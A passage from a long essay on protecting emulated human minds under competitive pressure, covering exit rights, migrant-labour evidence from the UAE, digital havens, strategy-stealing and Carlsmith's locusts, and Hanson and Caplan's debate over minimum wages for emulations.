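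These tariffs resemble those of Nordhaus's club, except that members of his club pay no tariff to one another. Here a government that promises a ban avoids only a fifth of the tariff. If the coalition wanted other buyers to join, it would do better to exempt them completely once they enforced the ban.

Even a ban that nearly every buyer enforced could harm the emulations it was meant to help. A human who loses her job in an export factory may find worse work or go home, but an emulation that loses its only clients can't pay for its hardware, and a lax state has no law requiring anyone to keep it running. The EU's regulation directs officials to consider what happens to workers when companies withdraw, and the directive lets a company keep a supplier if leaving would do more harm. A coalition could likewise phase in its ban and pay for displaced emulations to run elsewhere, if the lax state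 let them leave.

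## The case for exit and migration rights

A coalition can offer to run displaced emulations on its own computers, but the offer helps only those who can leave. Some political thinkers would make the freedom to leave the main protection. If every emulation had an exit right, an enforceable right to leave its employer or jurisdiction and run elsewhere, states that treated emulations badly would lose them to states that treated them well. Governments would then have to offer decent conditions to keep their residents, even without agreeing on a welfare floor.

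### Competing for residents

The economist Charles Tiebout gave the argument its standard form in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). Governments struggle to find out how much people want services such as parks and policing, since anyone who admits to wanting them may get a bigger tax bill. Tiebout argued that people reveal what they want when they choose where to live. A family that cares about schools, for example, moves to a town with good schools even though taxes are higher there.

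The model needs strong assumptions, and only some of them suit emulations.

| Tiebout's assumption | Does it fit emulations? |
| --- | --- |
| Residents can move freely | Sending a file is cheap, but an employer may control the file |
| Residents know what each town offers | An employer can control everything an emulation sees |
| There are many towns | Possibly, since a new jurisdiction needs little more than computers |
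| Nobody's income depends on where they live | Not if they live on wages |
| No town's services affect other towns | Not if copying in one state lowers wages in the rest |
| Towns stop recruiting at their best size | Only if havens turn emulations away |

The residents in Tiebout's model live on dividends, so they can choose a town without worrying about finding work there. Most emulations would have only their wages to live on, so they would need to find work wherever they moved.

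*The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* compares Tiebout's result to the first welfare theorem, under which ideal competitive markets reach a point where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The theorem doesn't guarantee anyone a decent income, so a market can be efficient even if most of its workers earn just enough to survive.

The philosopher Robert Nozick found the same limit in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asks the reader to imagine a world and fill it with people, each of whom may leave for a world they imagine themselves. Only worlds that nobody wants to leave will last, so nobody can be a tyrant. But the other inhabitants won't keep a member whose presence leaves them worse off, so each person can expect to receive about as much as she adds. For the real world, Nozick proposes a framework in which people may found communities of almost any kind,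 including strict and illiberal ones, as long as members are free to leave.

An exit right can free Hanson's contract lawyer from an employer who cheats or torments her, but it can't make her work worth more. Once copying has filled her trade with 10,000 lawyers, one more adds work worth 10 a month, which is also what it costs to run her. Even if every state in the world bid for her, none would offer more than 10 unless it valued her for something besides her work.

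The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that easy exit from an organisation can weaken "voice", meaning complaints from people who are unhappy with it, because those who care most about quality often leave first. In his example, the customers who would have complained loudest about the Nigerian railways switched to lorries, and the railways, which could count on public money, stayed bad. Similarly, if the boldest emulations left a lax state, the ones that remained might find it harder to get anything changed.

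There are also reasons to stay and complain. The blogger srconstantin (2014), in *Exit Voice and Empire*, argues that when one group is very successful, a dissatisfied member does better trying to shift it slightly than building a rival from scratch. An emulated lawyer whose clients and colleagues are all in one lax state might reason this way. But she would need some right to speak or vote there, which a lax state has no obligation to give her.

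### A central body that guarantees exit

Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) describes a world built on exit. A wizard reveals a chain of empty islands and gives a ship to any group that wants to found a colony. Conservative Christians, Objectivists and people who want to lose weight each set up communities with whatever rules they like.

The wizard then adds a united government, UniGov, which has the only army and uses it against any community that invades another or pollutes its neighbours. Anyone who wants to leave a community can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out. If the community tries to stop them, UniGov destroys it. UniGov also sends a teacher to every child, because children who have never heard of the other islands can't choose to go to one.

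unifixion, in *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, reads this as a global body with one narrow job, guaranteeing the right of exit. UniGov actually does quite a lot more. It collects taxes, hands out land, regulates how parents raise children, and no community can challenge it. By Bostrom's strict definition it is probably a singleton. So the best-known picture of a world protected by exit concedes a good part of the case for central power.

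Exit rights don't require the central power to decide how anyone should live. UniGov could let each island set its own rules on hours, pay and rest. If UniGov's army enforced a mistaken minimum welfare standard, every emulation would have to live under it, whereas a mistaken rule on one island would affect only those who stayed there.

Alexander himself doubts that exit would do much. Americans can move between fifty states with different taxes and laws, but few do so for political reasons, because they have homes, friends and jobs where they are. A newly copied emulation would own nothing and might know only the copies it worked with, so it would have less to leave behind. Hanson suggests that employers might copy whole teams that work well together, and such a team could presumably leave together too.

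### What happened when migrant workers could change jobs

The right to exit might help workers even if few of them use it. A 2011 reform in the United Arab Emirates provides an unusually good test because it changed the rules for most of the country's private workforce at once. Before the reform, a migrant whose contract had ended needed a "no-objection certificate" from the old employer to join another firm. Without it, the migrant had to renew the contract or leave the country for at least six months. From January 2011, workers whose contracts had ended no longer needed the certificate, but those who wanted to change firms mid-contract still did.

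Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2015), in *Worker Mobility in a Global Labor Market*, studied the reform using payroll records for about 427,000 workers, most of which they matched to government data on contracts. They compared what happened around the end of a contract before and after January 2011. Contracts normally lasted three years, so workers whose contracts ended just after the reform had signed them long before anyone was seriously discussing it.

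After the reform, workers' real earnings rose by about 11 per cent in the three months after a contract ended, compared with before. Some workers dropped out of the data, which could have distorted this figure, but the effect was still 3 per cent under the least favourable assumptions the economists tried. Workers were also more likely to stay with their firms, mainly because fewer went home.

The reform roughly doubled the chance that a worker would change jobs at the end of a contract, an increase of only about two percentage points. The 97 per cent who stayed got about the same raise. Employers seem to have paid more because workers could now leave. One employer complained to a newspaper that "now we will lose this control".

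The reform brought these gains but left some people who had not yet arrived worse off. Firms with more contracts expiring after the reform hired fewer new migrants and paid them about 3 per cent less, though these results were less robust. The published version, *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (2016), reports the same trade-off. The data cover pay and job changes, so they don't show whether employers stopped holding workers' passports or improved the labour camps.

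Naidu and colleagues estimate that firms paid workers about 56 per cent of what their work was worth before the reform, and that the reform raised this to as much as 73 per cent. These shares depend on a model of how firms compete, so they are less certain than the rise in earnings. If the same shares applied to the emulated lawyer when her work was worth 100 a month, an exit right would raise her pay from 56 to as much as 73. By the time copying had cut the value of her work to 10, her pay would be at subsistence with or without the right.

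### The copy that stays behind

Emulations could travel much more cheaply than migrant workers. Hanson assumed in one calculation that a brain model needs 10^15 bits of fast memory, and a ten-gigabit-per-second connection would send that much data in about 28 hours. Bostrom and Shulman think that such "teleportation" from one computer to another can count as survival, so an emulation need not regard leaving this way as dying.

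But sending a file doesn't remove it from the sender's computer. Suppose the lawyer asks to leave, and her employer sends her file to a haven but keeps a copy. One lawyer wakes up in the haven, and another wakes up at her old desk, remembering that she asked to leave. If a million emulations emigrate this way, a million copies will still be working for the employers they tried to escape.

Keeping a copy also removes the workers' threat to quit, which seems to have raised pay in the Emirates. When a worker left a firm there, the firm lost her experience and had to pay to recruit someone else. An employer with a saved copy loses nothing, because the copy has exactly the same experience and may not know that the original quit.

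An exit right would therefore have to cover the file as well as the mind. To avoid creating two of the lawyer, the employer could pause her, send the file, wait for the haven to confirm that it arrived intact, and then delete the paused version without running it again.

An employer can prove that it erased a particular disk, but not that it never made a second copy of the emulation. Special hardware might help if it kept each emulation encrypted under a key that never left the machine, because destroying the key would then make stray copies useless. But the encryption would have to start with the original scan, since a single unencrypted copy made at any point would defeat it. Hanson imagined a cruder safeguard, a physical "skull" that destroyed its contents if anyone broke in.

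Digital inspectors like those in Shulman's treaty scheme could search every computer their government knew about for copies that an employer had kept. But a backup on an unregistered computer would stay hidden, perhaps for years, until somebody ran it.

Employers could also object, more reasonably, that exit rights would discourage them from training workers. If a firm spends heavily on training an emulated surgeon and she leaves the next day, a rival can hire her without paying for the training. Bostrom and Shulman accept that it might be necessary to limit how individual digital minds sell the valuable knowledge they embody, so that people still invest in training them. Alexander's islanders face a similar problem when people grow up in a place with expensive schools and leave before paying for them, and he proposes an extra tax on those who do.

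The United Arab Emirates let workers leave only when their contracts ended. A similar law for emulations would have to specify whether contract length is measured in human time or the emulation's own time. Hanson describes tiny emulations that run about 260 times as fast as humans, and one of them would experience three human years under contract as 780 years.

### Who pays for the computer?

An emulation that reaches a haven needs hardware to run on. It may arrive with no savings, and if a lender paid for its creation, it may still owe the money. Hanson suggests that lenders could refuse to deal with an emulation if another copy in its family had deliberately defaulted. That would help honest borrowers get loans, but an emulation that fled its debts would make credit harder to get for every other copy in its family, and they might be the first to try to stop it.

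A generous haven could subsidize arrivals who earn too little. If it guarantees each one 20 a month and each can earn 10, a subsidy budget of a million a month supports 100,000 emulations. But if arrivals start with one lawyer and their number doubles every month, the budget falls short in the seventeenth month, for the same reason that an unconditional income guarantee fails.

The haven might instead run arrivals at a thousandth of normal speed, at a cost of 0.01 a month each, and let them wait for something better. The same budget would then support 100 million. At the same rate of doubling, this would postpone bankruptcy by only ten months.

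In Alexander's world, most communities can refuse newcomers, but the capital has to admit anyone who asks. This is sustainable because humans multiply slowly. A haven for emulations could forbid its own residents to copy themselves, but it couldn't stop employers elsewhere from copying workers and sending them over. Admitting everyone would even encourage this, since an employer could make as many copies as it liked and let the haven pay for their retirement.

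The haven could limit admissions, perhaps to one member of each family of copies or to emulations with a sponsor. Those it rejected would have a right to leave but nowhere to go. The haven could also charge the employer for each arrival, but it would need the employer's government to help it collect.

### Workers chosen because they stay

Even a perfect exit right does nothing for emulations that neither use it nor threaten to. This need not matter in an ordinary market. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* uses a survey of more than 500 households to argue that a small group of well-informed movers can pressure local governments to perform well for everyone. A town that wants to attract these movers has to run its schools and roads well, which also benefits residents who never considered moving.

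An employer could start a thousand different emulations, offer each one a real chance to leave, and make its next million copies only from those that declined. It would then know that these copies were unlikely to leave, and could treat them worse.

Bostrom and Shulman don't think informed consent is enough protection when an unusually compliant person can copy herself into "an enormous exploited underclass".

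They also suggest letting earlier saved states of a digital mind approve or veto later changes to it. Something similar could work for exit. If an employer had trained an emulation to be loyal, officials could run a version from before the training, show it how the trained version lived, and ask whether it would want to leave. This would catch loyalty that an employer had added, but it would miss people who were already that compliant when they were scanned, and copying would favour those people.

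Nozick went further than most defenders of exit in thinking that a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. If emulations could do that, one of them might commit millions of its copies to slavery, and those copies would remember agreeing without having done so themselves.

### Free soil and fugitives in Massachusetts

A haven also has to be able to keep the people it lets in from being taken back. Massachusetts had no slavery by the early nineteenth century, and in *Commonwealth v. Aves* (1836) its highest court held that Med, a girl of about six whose owner had brought her from New Orleans on a visit to Boston, was free. The court reasoned that nothing in the state's law allowed anyone to hold her as a slave.

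The ruling could free a slave whose owner brought her to Boston, but not one who had escaped there, because the US Constitution required every state to return fugitives to their owners.

Congress made the duty stricter with the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which barred accused fugitives from testifying in their own defence. The official who heard the case received ten dollars for sending someone back and five for letting them go. Federal officers returned Thomas Sims from Boston to Georgia in 1851 and Anthony Burns to Virginia in 1854, despite fierce local opposition. Many fugitives went on to Canada, where the American law did not apply.

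A haven for emulations could easily end up in the position of Massachusetts. It might declare any emulation running on its soil free but belong to a trade agreement that required members to return or delete stolen software. An employer would then only have to claim that a runaway was a stolen file. The haven couldn't refuse all such claims, because emulations would need to make them too. As Bostrom and Shulman point out, pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping it. An emulation whose file a thief had taken abroad would want it back.

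The two cases differ in what the emulation wants, so a haven would have to let it testify, which the 1850 law forbade alleged fugitives to do. Even then, the haven could mistake one emulation for another. Slave catchers sometimes seized free Black people by claiming they were fugitives, and two copies of one lawyer would be far harder to tell apart than any two humans.

### Rules that every state would have to keep

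One haven that could fund itself and refused to return anyone might be enough, even if other states continued to admit nobody. But every state that ran emulations would have to enforce rules protecting the right to leave, because the emulations that most needed those rules would be in whichever state refused to adopt them. At a minimum, the rules would have to include the following.

1. Somebody independent of the employer regularly tells each emulation, in private, that it can leave and where it could go.
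2. When an emulation leaves, the employer sends its latest state and keeps no copy that it could run.
3. No contract, debt or property claim can cancel the right to leave, though a creditor may still sue for the money.
4. Anyone who makes a copy first deposits enough money to run it elsewhere.

The deposit addresses the haven's bankruptcy because the total money deposited grows with the number of copies. A deposit covering a year's running cost would be 120 for each lawyer. A lawyer who left could use it to run at normal speed for a year while she looked for work, or at a thousandth of normal speed for a thousand years. An employer who kept a copy for ten years and never got the deposit back would pay about 10 per cent more for hardware, ignoring interest.

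The deposit is a modest cost, but a state that didn't require it would have an advantage over one that did, as with a welfare floor. States would agree on these four rules more easily than on a floor, because they wouldn't have to decide how much rest or pay makes a life decent. But the rules would be no easier to enforce, since checking that an employer has kept no hidden copy takes at least as much access to its computers as checking how many hours its emulations rest.

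## The case that protecting societies can hold their own without coordination

Treaties, border charges and exit rights work only if enough other states take part. A state wouldn't need them if it could protect its emulations and still remain competitive with other states.

States today have many policies that reduce their output. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. No rival has conquered them as a result. But he warns against relying on this record. Modern countries are far above subsistence, so they can absorb some waste, and technology changes so quickly that competition rarely has time to eliminate a bad policy before conditions change again. If technology stopped advancing, competition would have that time.

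A stronger argument is that decent societies can do whatever makes ruthless ones successful, and spend the results differently.

### Stealing a rival's strategy

The idea comes from game theory. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a cross anywhere, then follow that strategy as if she were the second player. Her extra cross can't hurt her. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

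The AI researcher Paul Christiano applied this to competition over the long-run future. In *Can goodness compete?*, a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" as roughly the claim that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy what their rivals do. He imagines a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, competing with a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible. Both need resources first, so they can behave identically until the end, when each uses its resources to make what it values.

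Suppose a protecting state owns 30 per cent of the world's computers, and lax states grow faster by running their emulations without rest. The protecting state could suspend its welfare floor and do the same. It would keep its 30 per cent, and once its rivals were no longer a threat, it could use that share to give its emulations good lives. Bostrom's case for a singleton rests on the assumption that a protecting state gives up output while it still has competitors, but this state would delay that sacrifice until the threat had passed.

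A less drastic version keeps the floor and makes up for it by cutting the owners' own spending. Suppose each state produces 100 a year. The lax state's owners spend 20 on themselves and reinvest 80. If the protecting state spends 10 on its floor and its owners spend only 10 on themselves, it also reinvests 80. People who care about the distant future have a reason to live frugally now, so a society of such people might afford a modest floor and still keep up. But this works only against rivals who spend some of their income on themselves, because a lax state that reinvested all 100 would still pull ahead.

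### Waiting until the race is over

Assadi traces the argument for waiting to a 2012 piece by Shulman, which Christiano elaborated the following year. It involves two hypothetical civilisations that settle space by sending out self-copying probes. One wants to fill the galaxies with happy people, and the other only wants to spread.

The first civilisation's probes must carry one additional instruction, to start creating good lives once they can't reach any more unclaimed galaxies. Any such probe already needs star maps, factory designs and a lot of software, so the instruction adds almost nothing to its mass. If it slowed the probe by one part in a billion, the probe would be ten light years behind after a journey of ten billion light years. Neighbouring large galaxies are typically millions of light years apart, so the first civilisation would lose very few of them.

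The delay stays small only because there is a limit to how far probes can reach. The universe is expanding, and sufficiently distant galaxies are receding too fast for any probe to catch. Without that limit, even a tiny difference in speed would eventually let the faster probes surround the slower ones and take nearly everything.

The same reasoning suggests a more hopeful reading of Bostrom's "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario. Constant work might be a stage that ends once all nearby matter is in use and the last useful probe has left. After that, nobody would gain from more work, and the residents could spend their time on music and friends.

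Protecting societies would have to keep wanting to protect digital minds. Storing the laws that require it would take little memory. Hanson's figure of 10^15 bits for a brain model is about 125 terabytes, so a gigabyte of welfare law would take up less than a hundred-thousandth of one emulation's memory. Error correction can preserve the text, but it can't stop the residents from repealing it. An emulation might give up a thousandth of what it enjoys in return for twice the resources to pursue the rest. That may well be a good bargain, but after enough such bargains, the emulation would have nothing left that it enjoys to use the resources for.

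### Territory that is hard to seize

If a neighbour can still take a state's wealth when the state stops waiting and starts to enjoy it, waiting has only delayed the state's defeat. The position therefore depends on a defensive advantage, at least once the state stops competing at full speed.

Assadi finds a possible precedent in the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. For a long time, farmers couldn't travel far enough by sea to reach the most isolated islands, which let people there keep hunting and gathering without any agreement with the farmers. Better ships ended that protection, so a protecting state would need a defensive advantage that new technology couldn't remove.

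Assadi mentions that physics may eventually protect societies from distant competitors, because in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another. Distance might help sooner. An invader has to carry its equipment across interstellar space and slow down on arrival, while the defender can draw on the materials of a whole star system. The defender can also put obstacles in the invader's path. If a ship moving at half the speed of light hit one gram of dust, the collision would release about as much energy as 3,000 tonnes of TNT.

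Speed also helps an attacker who only wants to destroy. A one-kilogram projectile at half the speed of light carries about three megatons of energy, and it doesn't have to slow down before it arrives. A defender ten light years away could see the launch ten years before the impact. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the warning would be about five weeks. Distance therefore seems a better defence against conquest than against destruction.

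A data centre can't move, it needs power and cooling, and one missile could wreck it. But a conqueror who wanted the emulations as workers would get little if the machines erased their encryption keys when anyone broke in. And since emulations are files, a state could store encrypted copies of its whole population in many places and restart them after an attack.

Hacking could undo much of this. If all of a state's computers shared one flaw, an attacker who found it could seize a million of them with little more effort than seizing one. The state could use several different designs and check its most important programs with formal proofs, though both would reduce its output. Its scattered backups would also give thieves more chances to steal copies of residents and run them without their consent, which the state wants to prevent. Assadi thinks it is unclear whether technology will ultimately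 favour defence. I would not put a probability on it, and nobody can yet test these designs against a serious attacker.

Secure property could protect an individual emulation much as defence protects a state. Suppose an emulated lawyer owns capital worth 200 that returns 5 per cent a month. The return covers her monthly running cost of 10, so she doesn't need to compete for work as long as the courts uphold her title. If she copies herself and splits the capital equally, each lawyer receives 5 a month and has to earn the other 5. Most of the copies in Hanson's scenario would start with debts instead of capital, so secure property would do little for them.

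### Carlsmith's locusts

According to Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition*, Carlsmith, who works on the character of the AI system Claude at Anthropic, doubts that those with good values can always copy the winning strategy. He distinguishes two problems that he thinks Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* conflates. In an arms race, both sides would prefer to have fewer weapons, so both gain from an agreement. In the harder problem, one side's values give it an advantage that it doesn't want to give up.

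His main example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust that reaches a new galaxy would burn everything in it to get to the next one 1 per cent sooner. The paperclip machine needs that matter for paperclips, so it would gladly agree with the utilitarian that both should go more slowly. The locust would refuse, and if the utilitarian copies it, she burns the resources she was hoping to use.

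A locust state would put all its output into more computers and more copies. A protecting state could match it for a while, but could stop to enjoy what it had produced only if its defences held. Carlsmith adds that locusts might also like building weapons, and then nobody could negotiate an end to the arms race.

Carlsmith lists other possible disadvantages. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal. They may spend resources protecting vulnerable people and making sure their successors share their values. Some bad ideas may be more persuasive, and an agent that never stops to reflect may get ahead of one that does. The most competitive strategy may involve suffering or exploitation that only a good agent minds. Carlsmith finds locusts the most worrying of these.

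He concedes that the example is "a little cheat-sy", because he can choose any rival from all possible value systems. Real competition might never produce a locust. But an agent that starts to value growth for its own sake may gain a small advantage over one that wants growth for some other purpose, so competition could favour partial locusts long before a pure one appeared.

A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that markets reward goodness, because firms compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets respond to people's wishes in proportion to their money. Emulations at subsistence would have no money to spare. Carlsmith is also wary of the argument that liberal societies have outcompeted dictatorships, since it rests on roughly a century of evidence about a few of the possible political systems.

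A reader who replied to the published talk is more optimistic, and thinks defence will probably beat attack in space, perhaps with 80 per cent probability. The reader therefore estimates that ignoring locusts entirely would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith had said in the talk that he often meets people who are confident about this, and that their confidence surprises him. The 80 per cent is a guess, not based on a model of combat. Even if it is right, a one-in-five chance of losing nearly everything is a large risk for a society to accept when it might be able to reduce it.

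The same reader raises two dangers that strong defences might not remove. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of space that would destroy everything it reached. If a small group could trigger it, someone would have to police every group, which again supports the case for a central power. The other is a rush to launch the first probes, which would put anyone who paused to think at a disadvantage.

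Carlsmith leaves open the possibility that a world of locusts would have some value. Locusts have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably need to be intelligent, and consciousness might come with any mind that can model itself. But if they were conscious, they could also be mistreated, which is what a welfare floor is meant to prevent. He still finds it plausible that unrestrained competition would turn out very badly, and he concludes that the best futures probably require constraining it a good deal. Another questioner proposed banning only locusts and leaving everyone else free. That would take much less control than running the world's economy, but somebody would still need the power to enforce it.

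### The emulations who work during the race

Carlsmith distinguishes between the labour in an economy, the values that direct it, and whatever those values are meant to benefit. If parents hire a guard to watch over their sleeping children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' love directs it, and the children benefit. If the guard is a machine that feels nothing, the parents can work it as hard as they like without making it suffer.

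Emulated guards have lives of their own, so a society that wants emulations to live well harms the kind of being it hopes to help if it overworks them to win. It can copy a paperclip maximizer's strategy without loss only if the workers' experience doesn't count.

How large the harm looks depends on how one counts it. Suppose the number of emulations doubles every month for two years with no welfare floor, then stays constant once a floor is introduced. Because most of the population appears near the end, the total unprotected running time equals only about six weeks of the final population's time, so protected time would match it about six weeks after the change. Someone who cared only about the total might think the later protection made up for the harm, but it would do nothing for an emulation whose employer deleted it after one shift in the first year.

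Emulations have one remedy that human workers lack, because the state could save each worker's file instead of deleting it and run it again after the race. If each eight-hour shift used a new copy, the state would have about 130 saved copies for each working computer at the end of the two years. If the computers did nothing else, each copy could run for nearly three days a year. Slow retirement for all the copies would again take only about 13 per cent of the computers. But later leisure wouldn't undo the hours already worked, and the copies would get none if the state lost the race.

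They would also have to trust the state to pay. By the end of the race, a state that had copied its rivals' hiring methods would be full of emulations selected for their willingness to work without rest, and they might see no reason to stop. The state could let officials restored from files saved before the race decide whether to stop, provided that nobody with more power objected. Assadi notes that waiting for a defensive advantage may require people to give up consumption now for benefits far in the future, and doubts whether they will. Here the people who decide to wait might not be the ones who go without, so waiting would be easier to choose but harder to make fair.

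The objection would be much weaker if digital minds could enjoy hard work. Assadi suggests that competition might give them more joy in their work, or more fear of doing it badly. If joy motivated them just as well as fear, a protecting state could compete at full speed without making anyone miserable, and there would be little to postpone. If fear worked better, the state would have to choose between its workers' welfare and its growth. The argument for acting without coordination is therefore most convincing for protections that reduce growth only slightly, such as slow retirement, because a state could maintain them throughout the competition.

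### Dai's other ways out

There are ways besides waiting to avoid a Malthusian outcome without a central power. Wei Dai's forum post *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a response to Hanson, lists six ways humanity might keep average living standards above subsistence. Dai was thinking mainly of ordinary human reproduction, and rapid copying makes several of these methods less effective.

| Dai's scenario | Needs a central power? | How it might apply to emulations |
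| --- | --- | --- |
| A singleton limits population everywhere | Yes | It would have to limit copying everywhere |
| Strong security lets communities limit their own populations | No | Works inside any state that limits copying and can defend itself |
| Nations limit population to keep more machinery per person | No | Works if extra emulations weaken a state |
| Economic growth never runs out | No | Output has to grow at least as fast as the number of copies |
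| Ideas divert people's efforts from having children | No | Weak, because a copy takes moments to make |
| Disease, war or other disasters keep numbers down | No | Survivors who doubled every month would replace a 99.9 per cent loss in ten months |

Strong security is the closest of these to the position in this section. In a reply under the post, Hanson objected that it might keep incomes high in the nations that limited their populations, but wouldn't keep the world's median income high. If a secure state had a million well-paid emulations and the rest of the world had 99 million at subsistence, the state would have kept its own emulations' incomes high, but the median emulation would still be at subsistence.

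Dai answered that security could still raise the global median if something else led most nations to limit their populations. With security, each nation could adopt its own limit even if others refused, whereas without it every nation would have to agree.

The machinery scenario might give a state a reason to limit copying. Emulations need computers that the state could otherwise use to run unconscious software, control factories or design weapons. A government that used them to run more emulated lawyers than it needed might fall behind one that balanced emulations and other uses better, so even a government that cared only about power might restrict copying. Dai believes China adopted its one-child policy for a similar reason. Hanson wasn't persuaded and told Dai to learn more growth theory. Dai replied that the argument bothered him too, but he couldn't say what was wrong with it.

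Even if it works, such a limit would raise emulations' earnings without guaranteeing that they keep them. In the earlier example, a government that stopped copying at 2,000 lawyers would hold their wage at 50, with a running cost of 10. It could then tax away the other 40 and spend it on weapons. Dai suggests that in peacetime a large stock of machinery could produce plenty of consumer goods, but a government preparing for war might not consider itself at peace.

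Dai's version of strong security involves holding off would-be immigrants as well as invaders, so the states best able to protect their own residents would also have to limit admissions, as a haven would.

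## The case against imposing a welfare floor

Every proposal so far assumes that a welfare floor would be good for emulations if someone could enforce it. Hanson doubts this, at least for floors on pay. He thinks most emulations on subsistence wages would be glad to exist. He expects that a much higher minimum wage would prevent most of them from existing and give people an incentive to run slaves in secret.

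Robin Hanson doesn't oppose regulation in general. In 2006 he debated his 1994 essay by email with James Hughes, a bioethicist who had called its scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson replied that he was not a libertarian, and that economists usually model a lightly regulated world first and consider policies afterwards.

### Fewer lives or poorer ones

Hanson told Hughes that creating someone whose life is worth living is good, and that he is grateful to the people who created him. He therefore counted it against any policy that greatly raises emulations' pay that it would prevent vast numbers of them from existing, though he added that this "need not be decisive". Hughes answered that only people who already exist have rights. He asked whether Hanson accepted what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living can be better than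 a small, happy one. Hanson said it had never seemed repugnant to him.

Even someone who agrees with Hanson about this could support a floor. Suppose clients spend 100,000 a month on contracts, as in the earlier example. At a wage of 10 the trade supports 10,000 lawyers, and at a legal minimum of 20 it supports 5,000. If the value of these lives simply adds up, the floor increases the total whenever a life at 20 is worth more than twice a life at 10. That could easily be true if life at 10 is barely worth living. If the higher wage raises the value of each life from 1 to 3, the total rises from 10,000 to 15,000. If it raises the value from 10 to 12, because subsistence life was already good, the total falls from 100,000 to 60,000. So Hanson's argument against a floor depends on subsistence lives being good, not just slightly better than nothing.

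Hanson expects emulations to have fairly good lives, and not only because they need not go hungry. In passages of *The Age of Em* that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes in a critical review, Hanson writes that most of their jobs would be at least modestly challenging, and that poverty would carry little stigma where nearly everyone was poor. He also reminds readers that almost all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago. Caplan asks whether hearing this would make a middle-class parent feel better about a child's poverty. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that calling the fact worth remembering is different from telling people not to worry.

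Human poverty is weak evidence about how poor emulations would fare. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports that people who live in poverty don't share the romantic view some others have of it. But their poverty often includes hunger and illness, which emulations could avoid, and someone can hate being poor and still be glad to be alive.

### When consent stops being evidence

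Hanson also relies on what emulations would choose. In the 1994 essay, he argues that people who copy themselves many times evidently prefer many poorer copies to a single richer one, much as parents accept the expense of children.

Bostrom and Shulman warn that somebody might have engineered such consent, and their worry about unusually compliant people applies here too. Suppose technicians scan 1,000 people, and only one of them would approve of a life of constant work. Employers make a million copies of that person and none of the others. The share of emulations who approve of their lives would then rise from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent, although the work is the same.

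Hanson could answer that employers have found someone who suits the work, and that her approval is as real as anyone else's. That may be right if she enjoys the work. But employers would be just as happy with a miserable worker who never refused, and the survey wouldn't distinguish between them. Bostrom and Shulman therefore propose two tests. A digital mind able to judge its own existence should be likely to approve of it, and nobody should create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve. They would regulate copying to prevent such lives. They don't object to giving minds particular motives, so an emulation that truly loved its work could pass both tests. They offer all these proposals tentatively and don't yet endorse them.

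### Caplan's review

Caplan thinks Hanson has misjudged which people employers would copy. He expects employers who can pick a few people out of billions to pick the most "robot-like", meaning humble workaholics with little personal life. He also asks why employers wouldn't use pain to motivate workers. Free workers would quit if a boss tortured them, but Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and Caplan thinks fear of execution motivated them powerfully.

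In a later post, Caplan (2016) explained how this might work with copies. An employer makes a few dozen copies of a worker, gives them life-or-death incentives, and records what they achieve. It then threatens every other copy with horrible pain for doing worse. Employers of humans can't do this because they don't know how much each worker can achieve.

Hanson replied that threats of pain seem useful only for routine physical work, and that the slaves of Stalinist Russia and Nazi Germany were not known for high productivity. He models emulations on the few hundred most productive people alive, who are not motivated by torture. Peter McCluskey, commenting under Caplan's later post, added that supervising emulations would be difficult. A human owner who checked on ordinary emulations once a day would leave them alone for three or four of their own years between checks. The owner could hire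 fast emulations as overseers, but McCluskey expects them to sympathise with the workers.

Neither Hanson nor Caplan has evidence about emulations, and Hanson's evidence about human motivation comes mostly from workers whose employers couldn't copy them or test them to destruction. Caplan isn't arguing for a floor. In a summary of his views, he wrote that the lives of conscious emulations would be "hard, if not hellish". But he doubts they would be conscious, and if they aren't, he considers the scenario wonderful for humans. Anyone who accepts his prediction but thinks emulations would be conscious has a strong reason to want some kind of protection for them.

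### Why a high legal wage might produce slaves

In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson argues that a minimum wage for emulations could lead to the enslavement its supporters fear most. If an emulation costs $10 a year to run and the legal wage is $100, anyone who runs a hidden copy saves $90 a year. That would tempt some people to copy ordinary emulations against their will and torture them into working on secret computers. If wages fell to about $10, most of the temptation would disappear. He considers letting wages fall a far more robust solution than constantly inspecting every object that might contain a computer.

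The hidden workers could also be an owner's own copies, as Hanson warned in the io9 interview, and these would presumably not complain. In the debate with Hughes, he imagined an emulation called John Smith who needs 10,000 employees for a new business. If each worker costs $1 a year to run and the legal wage is $100 a year, Smith would pay $1,000,000 a year for legal workers, or $10,000 for copies of himself plus the cost of hiding them.

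Hughes answered that many employers break minimum wage laws today, and that governments should respond by enforcing the laws better. How hard that would be depends on how much an owner saves by breaking the law. Suppose inspectors catch one hidden copy in twenty each year. If each copy saves its owner 90 a year, the fine has to exceed 1,800 per copy to deter him. If the legal wage is only 20, he saves 10, and the fine only has to exceed 200. The argument is therefore much weaker against a modest floor than against a high one.

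Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising wages to more than ten times their unregulated level. This upper limit is a judgement rather than a calculation, but it is generous. If unregulated wages only covered running costs, an emulation earning ten times as much per hour could work a tenth of the time and do as it liked for the rest.

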